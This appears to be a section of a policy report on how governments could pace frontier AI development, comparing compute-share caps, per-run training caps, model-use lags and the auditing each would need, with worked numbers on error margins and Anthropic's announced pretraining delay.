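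2. *Classify.* The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and people then sort the work. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much computing is idle because of spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use.
3. *Disclose.* Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the division, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use.
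4. *Audit.* A third party verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented allocations:

| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
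| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| *Total counted as capabilities* | *66%* | *20%* |

In an AI Futures Project blog post also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up more lasting rules.

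The 30 random projects would make false labels risky. If 5% of the computing outside capabilities research belonged to mislabelled projects, the chance that at least one of them appeared in a report would be 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. But the company writes the descriptions, so readers might not recognize a mislabelled project.

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry especially about mislabelled research and work on chips that are not in the log. As an example of the second problem, the AI Futures Project describes a developer paying another company to generate training data with AI and send it back. The group would forbid this, and would also forbid developers from training on records of their own customers' conversations.

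Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. They base this figure on an analysis of possible attacks, and a determined company may find others. If the figure means 6% of all the company's computing, the error for a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP every four weeks. Auditors could still confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but they could not rule out a secret 10^26 FLOP run.

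The percentage of compute a company uses for capabilities research can also fall while the amount grows. Epoch's power-based estimates put OpenAI's fleet at 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If a company with the smaller fleet used 66% of it on capabilities, that would be about 253,000 H100-equivalents. If it had cut the share to 20% by the time it had the larger fleet, it would be using 348,000, which is far less than if it had kept the share at 66% but more than it used a year before. Readers would need the total as well as the percentages to see this.

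More safety research doesn't necessarily mean slower development either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take extra computing for safety either from its customers or from capabilities research. If the lab takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The extra safety work still lowers the probability of catastrophe in the baseline case, from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%. But a company that reported this shift in computing as a slowdown would be misleading people.

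Auditors can use this scheme if the company lets them read its logs. A rival state would also need technical checks on the chips, and the tools for those checks are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026).

### What counts as improving capabilities?

Companies often cannot separate safety research from capabilities research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants. Product work can also serve research, since an engineer who makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes it cheaper to run in experiments.

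Westover and Sheffield (2026) write in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the definition should cover activities for which a limit on computing would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to avoid the limit. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a project.

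Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all of these conditions, but a company under a tight cap could do little safety research and serve few customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities, though they would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI. They also accept misclassifying activities that use very little computing. This is sensible while progress depends on large experiments, but a good idea from a small project could still make every later training run more efficient.

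The AI Futures Project's proposal tries to avoid the problem by making safety research public. Companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share for capabilities would be paying for work that benefited its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the research was published. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best code in work they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to its strongest models. The group suggests starting with a safety requirement of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

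A rule that all computing must serve customers, which would amount to a pause in training, would be even easier to check because auditors would not need to classify any research. A company could still generate training data in advance, and its staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

### Caps on training compute

Verifying a cap on the size of each training run requires much less classification. The verifier counts the operations in the run from the developer's logs. Without those logs, outside estimates are often too imprecise to show whether a run stayed below the cap.

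The greater weakness is that a cap on each run does not limit how much developers learn between runs. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after two years a run at the cap would achieve what once took four times as much computing. Kaplan already thinks developers could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any run. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

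*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total computing a company uses for internal research. According to the post, six-month pauses in training runs, taxes on tokens and bans on new data centres all have significant downsides and would be unattractive on their own. Unlike a percentage cap, a fixed total would not allow more research computing as the company bought more chips. To check compliance, a verifier would need the complete log and definition of research that Dean and Larsen's scheme also requires.

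### Delays before a new model helps with research

Legislators could instead restrict which models a company uses to build the next ones. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions. Under a lag, researchers may use only models that are at least a set number of months old, or models no more capable than those the company had that long ago. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a set level of capability. Either rule can apply only to internal research or to customers as well.

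Amodei proposed a cooling-off period of some days, while the AI Futures Project suggests a delay of nine months. Anthropic's best internal models gained about 3.5 points a month on its capability index between August and November. At that pace, a 30-day delay would leave researchers with a model about 3.5 points weaker than the newest one. A nine-month delay would leave them more than 30 points behind, which is more than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. However, the delay itself would presumably slow the pace.

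A lag that covered only internal research, like the one in California's SB 27, might lead a company to release models sooner while its development slowed. A lag that covered only release would delay models, but research could continue as before.

The verifier would need to know when training finished and how staff used each model, and the company holds both records. A company could declare a model finished and then keep improving it but call the work fine-tuning, or it could describe research as testing. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Lifland argues that even a delay in internal use requires verified accounting of computing power, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

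Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, writing under the forum names elifland and romeo, judge compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and say they may change their minds. Setting aside political feasibility, they would combine the two approaches, because a cap slows development immediately and a lag or freeze brings longer-term benefits. Their preference for caps is not an independent endorsement of Dean and Larsen's scheme, because Romeo Dean is one of the two people who proposed it.

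### Who would notice that the company had not slowed down?

In this example, the company that halved its releases uses 66% of its computing to improve capabilities, and each of its four training runs takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what a verifier would find under each rule.

| What the rule limits | Where the evidence is | What a verifier would find |
|---|---|---|
| Number of releases | Public launches | Half as many, as promised |
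| Pretraining loss | The company's measurements of its raw models | Continued progress if pretraining improves, but little change if the gains come from reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | Tests of internal models | Continued progress from either stage |
| Share of computing for capabilities | The company's log of jobs | Still 66% |
| Each training run, at 10^26 FLOP | The company's training logs | No breach |
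| Total computing for research | The company's log of jobs | No reduction, and a breach if the limit is lower than current use |
| Research use of models less than nine months old | The company's access records | A breach as soon as staff use a new model for research |

A report on how the company divides its computing could reveal within two weeks that development had not slowed. If fewer launches attracted fewer customers, the company could move the spare chips to research, and research's share of computing might even rise from 66% to 70%. The loss and capability measurements would also help if they covered the two models the company did not release. Launch dates are the only evidence here that the public can check without the company's help, and they wrongly suggest a slowdown.

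Anthropic has made a promise that targets development. On November 30, Amodei announced voluntary steps to accompany his proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). 机器之心 reports that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and turn its efforts to alignment research and protecting model weights. Delaying pretraining affects development more directly than delaying a release, but outsiders do not know when the run was originally due to start and cannot see whether it has started since.

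The company could also make up some of the lost time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that labs under a pretraining limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Anthropic could do the same during its own six-week delay. If its researchers found methods that were 20% more efficient, a run planned for 100 days would take about 83, recovering about 17 of the 42 days.

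Embedded evaluators could check the original schedule and confirm from the training logs that the run had not begun early. To find out whether the delay also slowed research, they would need to know how the chips were used in the meantime. Anthropic published a breakdown of its computing in September, so a comparable breakdown for December and January would show whether it had moved computing from capabilities to alignment.
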